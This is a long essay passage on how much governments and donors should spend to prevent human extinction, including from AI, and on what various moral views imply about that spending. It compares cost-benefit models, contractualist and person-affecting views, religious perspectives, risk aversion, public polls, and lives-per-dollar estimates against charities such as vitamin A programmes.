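A government that followed the longtermist argument could pay scientists large salaries to stop working on any technology that posed even a very small risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. It might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley say that voters would not put up with this for long, and that there are moral objections to forcing it on them. Cost-benefit analysis limits such measures because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay.

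They also criticise a hybrid approach that they find in Matheny's work. It counts future lives when estimating a project's benefits, then judges the project by what governments ordinarily pay to save a life. Governments that funded everything justified this way would spend far more than most citizens could accept.

Shulman and Thornley object to one longtermist argument. Someone can care a great deal about future generations and still think a government may demand only so much of the living. They also think that staying within the limit would give up little safety, because the best measures against extinction already pass the test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape would destroy humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes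 only a quarter of a point.

The main exception is refuges, which would protect few living people but might let humanity recover. Shulman and Thornley would spend as much on these as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's condition for how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what level of spending would be best. He was struck that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

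His model has a typical person with income *y*, who spends *x* on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The remaining risk, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. If she survives, the rest of her life is worth *V* to her, after discounting. She chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × *V*

where u(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption. She should stop spending when one more dollar would cost her as much satisfaction now as it would gain her in expected future life:

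u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × *V*

Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(*c*) × *c* gives Jones's condition:

*x* / *c* = [−δ′(*x*) × *x* / δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [*V* / (u′(*c*) × *c*)]

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal effectiveness times risk times the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 years if a life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 per person per year.

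For a rough lower bound, Jones supposes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of itself, and that the risk is 1% over two decades. This gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

We can check this in dollars. Spending 1.8% of a year's consumption comes to about $1,000 per person. Another $10 each raises spending by 1%, which lowers a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size, or 1 in a million in absolute terms. If we value a life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 per person, so the benefit of the last $10 just equals its cost.

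The effectiveness figure is a guess, and Jones prints it with a question mark. He wrote in a January 2025 draft that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal", but by March he said only that it "could be optimal".

### When the best amount is nothing

For his main results, Jones assumes that no amount of spending can remove all of the risk and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline case, which gives no weight to future generations, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% of GDP. It rises from 15.8% to 29.5% if people also care about one future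 generation as large as the present one.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. Gilson (2026) reported Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

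Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation, this happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best amount is zero. The best amount is also zero if spending is only a fifth as effective.

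However, the baseline result is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy appears to come from the 10 in the product. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but compares the gain with only one year's lost consumption. Without the 10, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero even in the baseline. Some spending would be worthwhile if the risk were roughly 3% instead of 1%, or if the first dollars were about three times as effective.

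His large percentages are therefore poor evidence that work to prevent extinction pays for itself. The simpler calculation, which gives 1.8%, avoids this problem if we read that figure as a share of one year's consumption, spent once. That is about $340 billion for the whole country, close to the cost of Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme.

The two studies also make very different assumptions about how much spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.004 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the combined risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war by at least 0.1 percentage points. The first few billion dollars may well reduce risk by more than Jones's baseline implies, because simple precautions usually come first, but nobody has measured this for AI.

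Some economists doubt that spending alone can make AI safe. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether investment in safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where economists discussed Jones's paper, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk is to slow AI dramatically, but says this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main drawback of making AI safer is that people would have to wait longer for its benefits, which a research budget does not count.

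### Whether everyone's death is the sum of single deaths

The value of a statistical life is estimated from the choices people make about small, separate risks, such as road accidents. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as all the individual deaths added together, and that society may not be willing to pay on that basis.

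To test this, she looked at US spending on asteroids. She guessed that a decade of this work, at a generous $3 billion, had halved the chance of a strike that destroys all or a substantial part of the country. That lowers the probability by 1.2 in 100,000 over the ten years. In a population of 340 million, this saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

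This could mean that people care less about dying together than about dying separately. Chevalier also suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities and so fail to press for more spending. Countries may also spend less because they hope to benefit from what others spend. Her figure measures what the government has been willing to pay, which may be less than the protection is worth to the people who receive it. She accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly more in reducing the risk from AI.

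Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower an American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year. Changes of this size are familiar from road safety, and studies of the value of life often use changes of around 1 in 10,000. Unlike road deaths, the deaths in a catastrophe would come all at once. Shulman and Thornley think preventing such deaths should, if anything, be valued more highly, because British and American officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, and dying in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic would also be unpleasant. A parent might add that a catastrophe would kill her children as well, which the amount she would pay for her own safety may not reflect.

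### Lives that AI might save

Unlike a pandemic, advanced AI might also save lives, by curing diseases that would otherwise kill many of the people alive today. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, they should accept a 33% risk. If it loses value faster, they should accept 2% or less, because the extra consumption would improve their lives too little to justify a greater risk of death. But if AI also halves death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of around 25%, because dying of a disease is as bad for them as being killed by AI.

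Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this much further. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence would keep their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

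which holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares this to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

He does not conclude that we should launch at any risk below 97%, because waiting may make the technology safer. His fuller models often favour a delay, usually of a few years. He also sets aside the interests of future generations. Still, his result makes it harder to defend all work against extinction by counting only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about 0.8% of humanity a year. If AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it allowed.

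Safety work that causes no delay is much easier to justify, because the greater the benefits AI could bring, the more people lose if it kills them first. On Bostrom's assumptions, removing one percentage point of risk adds 14 years to each person's life expectancy. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also model a future in which AI brings great prosperity. They find that eliminating a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 70% or more of consumption every year.

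### Passing and failing the test

A project that is worth its cost to people alive today is not fanatical, because its justification doesn't depend on vast stakes. Thornley's example of spending $1 billion to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 easily meets this standard. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, at $12,500 each.

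That does not make the project the best use of $1 billion. A government that values a life at $14.2 million will approve anything that saves one for less, but the best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars.

Some extinction work fails the test. The Spaceguard Survey's 1-in-3-billion reduction in extinction risk saves fewer than three present lives in expectation. Those lives are worth about $38 million, roughly half of what the survey cost, so its other benefits, such as protection against smaller impacts, would have to cover the rest. The $1.2 billion search for the remaining large asteroids would save about 0.03 present lives from extinction, at $45 billion a life. Funding that search to prevent extinction requires a reason beyond saving people alive today.

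## What other moral views and belief systems recommend

Cost-benefit analysis depends on some disputed moral assumptions. It adds up small benefits to many people, which some philosophers think we should not do. It also counts only the deaths, although others think the end of humanity would be a further loss. The commenter on the Forum thought the case for preventing extinction would hold despite such disagreements, because many belief systems besides longtermism would recommend trying to prevent it.

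In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Nanda defends nearly the same claim. Nanda works on AI safety but is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, and cares more about people alive now than about distant generations. Nanda thinks these opinions make almost no difference to what we should do, because a risk of 1% from AI or 0.1% from a pathogen matters on most reasonable moral views. We also don't have to accept expected value as a general rule to take such risks seriously, since nearly everyone agrees that bridges and planes should fail far less often than once in a thousand times.

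This shows that the danger is important, but not that it should come first. Nanda grants that someone could accept both figures and still reasonably consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. One reader thought this concession undid the argument, because if people need longtermism to get from "very important" to "most important", longtermism greatly affects what they should work on. Another reader pointed out that a 1% risk is a reason to act only if someone has a good plan for lowering it, and that many people in the field think careless work would raise it.

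Nanda replied that such disagreements are mostly about facts, and that people who accept the probabilities rarely put another cause first. That may be true of the people Nanda meets, but many of them probably learned both the probabilities and the priorities from the same community. We have to look at the moral views and belief systems themselves to find out how far the agreement extends.

### Person-affecting views

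On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Nobody suffers from never having been born, so failing to create a trillion happy people isn't bad for anyone. Someone who holds this view will reject Bostrom's calculation but can accept everything in the previous section, because extinction would still kill 8 billion people.

On the person-affecting view, how humanity ends matters a great deal. A pandemic that killed everyone within a year would be about as bad as anything could be. If everyone freely chose not to have children and the last people died of old age, the only losses would be any hardship and loneliness those last people suffered. A disease that killed 99% of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, since it would cause 7.92 billion deaths instead of 8 billion. This view therefore strongly supports vaccines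 but gives only weak support to refuges, and it may count against long delays to an AI that could cure diseases.

In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that living people have more at stake than their own lives. He imagines that you will live to a normal age but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects that many of us would lose interest in cancer research, in writing books and in much else that we now find worthwhile. He concludes that, in one sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, because its imminent end would do more to stop us from valuing other things.

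If Scheffler is right, even a painless extinction would be very bad for the last people, and a person-affecting view gives us a reason to prevent it. But his evidence is how we imagine we would react. People with a terminal illness often keep caring about their gardens and their friends, and a doomed generation might do the same.

### Comparing claims one at a time

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version, imagines a technician called Jones who is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. You can free him only by briefly interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Most people think you should help Jones, however many millions are watching. Contractualists explain this by comparing his complaint with each viewer's separately. His is much stronger than any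 one viewer's, and they don't allow the viewers' complaints to be added together.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both applied this kind of reasoning to extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), who criticise their arguments in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that both reject the claim that causing extinction is wrong because it would keep many people with worthwhile lives from being born. Finneron-Burns thinks a contractualist can object to the pain, early deaths and psychological harm that existing people would suffer, but not to the absence of people who will never exist.

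This dispute may matter less than it seems for choosing between charities. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets) argues that even if possible people have claims, those claims are extremely weak. A man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his life and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so one couple could have any of about 7 × 10^17 different children. Preventing extinction therefore hardly improves the prospects of any particular child.

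The remaining claims are those of people already alive. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the treatment saves ten. But the research improves each person's chance of survival by only 5 in 10 million, while each patient will die without Arthur's help. If Arthur compares claims one by one, he must pay for the treatment.

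The same reasoning counts heavily against a career in preventing extinction. In the example of 10,000 workers, the average worker lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10 million, which saves 800 lives in expectation. But this reasoning compares claims one at a time, and each of those 8 billion people has a weaker claim than a single identified person whom the worker could otherwise save. It therefore favors saving the identified person, and would do so even if there were 80 billion others.

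Some contractualists allow weaker claims to add up, provided that each is strong enough to be relevant to the stronger claim. Curran proposes that a claim is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that harm in order to save the other person. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will hit him, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. Driving about 50 miles carries a 1-in-10-million risk of death, and most of us would think badly of someone who refused to do that to save a child. So the small claims fail Curran's test too, and may not add up against the patient's.

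### Before and after the outcome

These comparisons are based on claims judged ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, by how much the action improves each particular person's prospects. One can also judge claims ex post, by looking at possible outcomes and considering "the person who would die", whoever that is.

Curran illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard will almost certainly die unless he gets all five. Five other people could each take one dose as a vaccine. Without it, exactly one of them will catch the same deadly disease, but nobody knows which. Bernard's claim is about five times stronger than any other ex ante, because each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of dying. The claims are equal ex post, because someone will die either way.

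The ex post method looks more promising for extinction work, because somebody has a claim to be saved from death, not just from a small risk of it. If the 100 million people in Arthur's case faced separate risks, such as household accidents, he could expect about 50 more of them to die if he treated the patients instead of funding the research. Those 50 people would have strong claims to be saved, so he should fund the research.

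But in a catastrophe everybody dies or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which exactly 50 people die. Arthur can be almost certain that nobody will die because he treated the patients. The research has only a 5-in-10-million chance of making the difference, so an ex post contractualist must discount each of the 100 million possible complaints to almost nothing before comparing it with a patient's, and will therefore also favor treating the patients.

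It is odd that Arthur should prevent the accidents but ignore the catastrophe, since each person in the country faces the same risk from either and the expected number of deaths is the same. Curran accepts the difference, arguing that Arthur could tell the patients he expected to save fifty people if the risks were separate, but not if everyone would die together. Someone in the country might answer that the possibility of everyone dying together is not a good reason to do less for them.

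### When the risk reduction is large

Under contractualism, the answer depends on how much protection each person gets. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing extinction clearly takes priority over helping the global poor if extinction is probable enough and one can make a large enough difference. But it doubts that most people should think this describes the choice we actually face, and it treats one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, as a common assumption about what efforts against extinction might achieve.

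Bednets help each recipient only a little. Suppose $4,000 spent on nets saves one life, and each net costs $5 to deliver and protects one person. Then 800 nets save one life, so each recipient's risk of death falls by 1 in 800. We can compare each recipient's claim to a net with the claims that different kinds of extinction work would satisfy.

| Action | Cut in each person's risk of death | Strength of claim, if a bednet recipient's is 1 |
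|---|---|---|
| Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% | 1 in 100 | 8 |
| One bednet | 1 in 800 | 1 |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme (for Americans) | 1 in 1,800 | 0.4 |
| One basis point | 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 |
| $1 billion spent on AI safety (Thornley's example) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.008 |
| One average career, in the example of 10,000 workers | 1 in 10 million | 0.00008 |

Even a contractualist who never adds claims together would prefer a treaty that achieved the first of these to bednets. Shulman and Thornley's programme would narrowly lose to bednets on that strict view, but its claims are close enough in strength to a bednet recipient's that a contractualist who allows some adding could count them. Rethink Priorities gives a comparable case, in which it is permissible to save 1,000 people from a 49% chance of death instead of one person from a 50% chance. The average career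 loses to bednets on both views.

The table also shows a problem for anyone who judges claims ex ante. If a bednet recipient's claim is only to a 1-in-800 cut in risk, it also loses to the claim of an identified dying patient. A charity with $4 million could save about 1,000 people with nets or one named patient with a very expensive operation, and the strict contractualist would have to pay for the operation. That seems a good reason to doubt the strict view, whatever one thinks about extinction. Curran recognises that her argument might count against contractualism, since it would also rule out much of what we do to prevent natural disasters. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently both require us to save people like Jones at the expense of the many and permit us to guard against catastrophes.

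### Humanity as something worth keeping

Many people would find it sad if humanity ended, even if they didn't think the unborn had lost anything. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems different because no one would be left alive afterwards. Some philosophers explain why this matters by appealing to the happy lives that would be lost. Others appeal to the value of humanity itself, which we have reason to conserve, as we do other valuable things that already exist.

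Frick takes the second position in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that we should try to sustain humanity because it has final value (value for its own sake), not because we ought to maximise the number of happy lives. Similarly, we can think it important that Welsh survives without thinking that the more people speak it, the better.

Frick's view gives us a reason to prevent even a painless extinction, but that reason does not grow with the size of the future. We would be saving the same thing whether humanity would go on to have a trillion members or 10^24. The view therefore avoids Bostrom's enormous numbers, but it also leaves us without a figure for how many present lives it would be right to give up for a slightly better chance of human survival.

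Ord (2020) collects several further reasons to prevent extinction in *The Precipice*, one of which concerns the past. He quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Earlier generations built up the knowledge, institutions and art we enjoy. We cannot benefit them in return, but we can pass these things on. If we let humanity die out, we would fail them as well as our descendants.

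Ord also suggests judging humanity's character as we would a person's. A teenager who risks her whole future for an evening's excitement is reckless and impatient, and a civilisation that does little about dangers of its own making has the same faults. A virtue ethicist can reach this judgement without a calculation. But prudence also includes not worrying too much, and a virtuous civilisation must also be compassionate to the sick and hungry. An appeal to character therefore supports taking pandemics seriously, but it gives a government much less help in choosing between a pandemic programme and a hospital.

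### A Christian view

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) applies the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, to existential risk. He focuses on cases in which humanity destroys itself and no other intelligent beings take its place, and concludes that reducing this risk is extremely important.

His first argument comes from natural law. Aquinas thought that our natural inclinations, which include having and raising children, reveal God's purposes for us. Individuals may remain celibate, but the human race as a whole has a duty to continue. If we wiped ourselves out, we would collectively and permanently fail in this duty and lose the chance to achieve any other human purpose on Earth.

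Riedener also appeals to humility. Aquinas considered pride the most serious sin, because a proud person claims powers that belong to God, such as power over life and death. Riedener thinks humanity would show such pride if it died from a weapon, a pathogen or an AI that it had wrongly believed it could control. He also argues that human beings have a special dignity, since Aquinas held that they alone among physical creatures can know God and are made in God's image.

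Christians might answer that God would not allow humanity to end, that we would not intend our own extinction, or that extinction is not imminent. Riedener rejects all of these as reasons for doing nothing. But Christian opinion has never been uniform. Riedener also notes that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

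The argument from pride applies to dangers that people create, so it gives no obvious reason to search for asteroids. Riedener also asks what humanity ought to do collectively, not what each person must do. A collective duty to survive does not oblige a particular Christian to work on biosecurity, just as it does not oblige her to have children.

The Catholic Church has since addressed the danger directly in *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on AI from two Vatican departments. The departments mentioned researchers' fears that autonomous weapons could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and wrote that this danger demands serious attention. They called for ethical scrutiny of weapons, which is far from ranking extinction above poverty or war.

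### Risk aversion

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that caution can count against preventing extinction. If humanity survives, its long future may be happy, but it may also be full of misery. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, and a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse one.

The Cardiff University blog post *Choosing a future for humanity* introduces the idea with a birdwatcher. One reserve is certain to have ten species she has never seen. Another has a 60% chance of twenty and a 40% chance of none. The second offers twelve species in expectation, but many people would choose the first, and this does not seem unreasonable. They give worse outcomes more weight than an expected-value calculation would. One rule that fits their choice is to square the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. The second reserve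 is then worth only 0.6² × 20, or 7.2 species.

Now suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 10% chance of a trillion happy lives and a 2% chance of a trillion miserable ones, and that otherwise the good and bad in its future cancel out. Count extinction as zero. In expectation, survival is worth 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 trillion happy lives. The risk-averse rule starts from the worst outcome, minus one trillion, and adds each improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well:

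−1 + 0.98² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 ≈ −0.03

Survival is then worse than extinction. Counting the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive would not change this, because 8 billion is less than 1% of a trillion. But if the chance of the miserable future were below about 0.5%, the same rule would favour survival. Nobody can estimate that chance well enough to rely on either answer.

In a later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that even if longtermists are right about what is valuable, morality does not require us to maximise expected value and may not permit it. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that something is wrong with the longtermist's premises, but he remains agnostic about what to conclude. He has also argued that people who are not risk-averse should take account of the more cautious attitudes of those their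 choices affect. A utilitarian could reply that only people's happiness matters, so their attitudes to risk count only if ignoring them makes somebody less happy.

The argument is mainly a problem for people who base their case on the far future. If we consider only people alive today, extinction is the worst outcome, so a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome strengthens the case for preventing it.

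### Views on which extinction is no further loss

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) contrasts several views of what would be bad about extinction. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is bad in addition to whatever people suffer when it happens. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ceased to exist.

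Someone who holds the equivalence view should still be horrified by an AI that killed everyone, because it would kill 8 billion people against their will. They disagree with longtermists about how much worse it is for everyone to die than for 99% of people to die. For them, the difference is about 80 million deaths. On a further-loss view, it could be far greater than the difference between no one dying and 99% dying.

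Pro-extinctionism is an exception to the claim that almost any outlook favours preventing extinction. People may hold this view because they believe that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, or that humans do more harm than good to other animals. Many of them would still oppose killing anyone to cause extinction, but they have much less reason to spend money on preventing a painless extinction.

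The philosopher Toby Handfield holds a less extreme view. He argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of the people in its last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects these will eventually favour ending the species. His argument concerns how humanity should end, since it cannot last forever, so a reader could accept it and still want to stop a pandemic this year.

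### What the public thinks

Philosophers' theories may not match what most people believe. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published *The psychology of existential risk*, based on surveys of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most participants thought humanity should try to prevent its extinction. The researchers also asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. In the basic version of the British survey, fewer than a quarter of participants thought the greater difference was between the second and third outcomes. Most were thinking about the immediate deaths, in line with a person-affecting view.

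More people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when told that survivors would build an extremely good future. So the public shares the goal of preventing extinction, but many people don't think of the longtermist reason for it without prompting.

More recent polls have asked about AI. In mid-2025, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That October, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of the 2,000 American adults it surveyed thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of advanced technology, was campaigning for that policy. Neither poll asked what respondents would give up for such a policy.

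The institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories are very unlikely to share a moral theory. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

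The signatories may also have signed for different reasons. The preamble mentions extinction alongside unemployment, loss of freedom and threats to national security, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign out of concern for jobs. The list is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence extends far beyond longtermists, but weaker evidence that all the signatories would pay to prevent extinction.

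### Agreeing to act and disagreeing about how much

Suppose again that a $1 billion project would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and that 10^17 people will live in the future if humanity survives. We can ask people with different moral views how many lives they would have to be able to save for certain before they preferred saving those lives to funding the project.

| View | What the project achieves | Sure rescue that would be better |
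|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian, counting 10^17 future people | 1 trillion lives in expectation | None possible, with 8 billion people alive |
| Person-affecting, maximising expected value | 80,000 lives in expectation | More than 80,000 people |
| Strict contractualist | A 1-in-100,000 cut in risk for each person | One person |
| Frick's, on which humanity has final value | A slightly better chance that humanity continues, besides the lives | Depends on how much humanity's survival is worth |

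If the money had no other use, people with any of these views could support the project. But the utilitarian would fund it even if the money could instead rescue everyone in a large city, while the strict contractualist would not fund it if the money could rescue one drowning child. People with different beliefs may sign the same statement or tell a pollster that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but this doesn't show which of these trades they would accept.

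## Comparing extinction work with a sure good

The usual alternative to funding extinction work is a charity that reliably saves lives. In January 2025, GiveWell's cheapest such charity was Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme, at about $3,500 per life saved. The strongest claim for extinction work is that it should take priority over charities like this one. For that to be true, it must save more lives for the same money, at least in expectation.

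### Lives per dollar

Tarsney makes the comparison with figures he regards as conservative. He starts from the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and supposes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. He takes the cost of lowering that risk from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to international standards would cost $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that they would cut the risk of extinction by only a hundredth, because anyone who built a pathogen to kill everybody would probably design it to resist medical treatment and prevention.

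The risk reduction is therefore

1% × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

Dividing by $250 billion gives 4 × 10^-17 per dollar. If the future holds 10^17 lives, each dollar saves

4 × 10^-17 × 10^17 = 4 lives

in expectation. A donor with $3,500 could save one child with vitamin A or 14,000 people, nearly all of them not yet born, with biosecurity.

If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the whole programme saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $3.1 million each. The US government would approve that, since it values a life at $14.2 million, but the vitamin A programme saves nearly 900 times as many people per dollar. On these figures, all of the extinction programme's advantage came from future people.

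Other estimates of what money can achieve are much more optimistic. Tarsney cites one by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who thought in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

| Estimate | Cut in risk per dollar | Cost per present life | Lives per dollar if the future holds 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's figures for biosecurity | 4 × 10^-17 | $3.1 million | 4 |
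| Greaves and MacAskill on AI safety | 10^-14 | $12,500 | 1,000 |
| Todd on extinction risk in general | 10^-13 | $1,250 | 10,000 |

If Todd is right, extinction work does more good for people alive today than the best health charities, even without counting the far future. But his estimate is 2,500 times as optimistic as the one Tarsney uses, and Tarsney says that published figures of this kind are scarce and rely heavily on guesswork.

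There is some indirect evidence that ambitious projects can succeed. Tarsney mentions Norman Borlaug, whose work on crops may have saved more than a billion people from starvation, and Viktor Zhdanov, who persuaded the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox. Their successes suggest that the chance of doing enormous good does not shrink as fast as the good grows. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because Borlaug could see whether the wheat grew, while someone trying to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether it would have happened.

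At Tarsney's rate, biosecurity matches vitamin A if the future holds about 7 trillion lives, or ten billion people per century for roughly 70,000 years. Seven trillion is a tiny fraction of 10^17. So the comparison depends on whether humanity can expect to last anywhere near 70,000 years if it survives this century.

### The value of one safer century

The figure of 10^17 assumes that if we get through this century, our descendants will live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* drops this assumption. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each brings the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on. The expected value of the future is

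*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% per century this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*) × *r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*. If we survive, we get this century, worth *v*, and the future that follows, worth *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*. Together these come to *v* / *r*. The action is therefore worth

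(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk leaves more to remove but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value.

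In this model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for extinction work, though many people expect it to. If an action removes a fixed share of the risk, its value is the same whether the risk is high or low. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable, because removing one point is worth 0.01 × *v* / *r*.

In Tarsney's example, the programme removes a hundredth of a tenth of the total risk, so *f* is 1 in 1,000. With ten billion lives in a century, it saves 10 million lives. The estimate falls from four lives per dollar to one life per $25,000, about seven times the cost of saving a life through the vitamin A programme. The gap per year of life is smaller, roughly $250 against $100, because lives in the model last a hundred years.

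In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie for leaving other dangers out of their calculations. People saved from a pathogen may still die in a nuclear war. If other threats bring the total risk to 20% per century while biological risk stays at 0.1%, the programme removes only 1/20,000 of the total risk, and each life saved costs $500,000.

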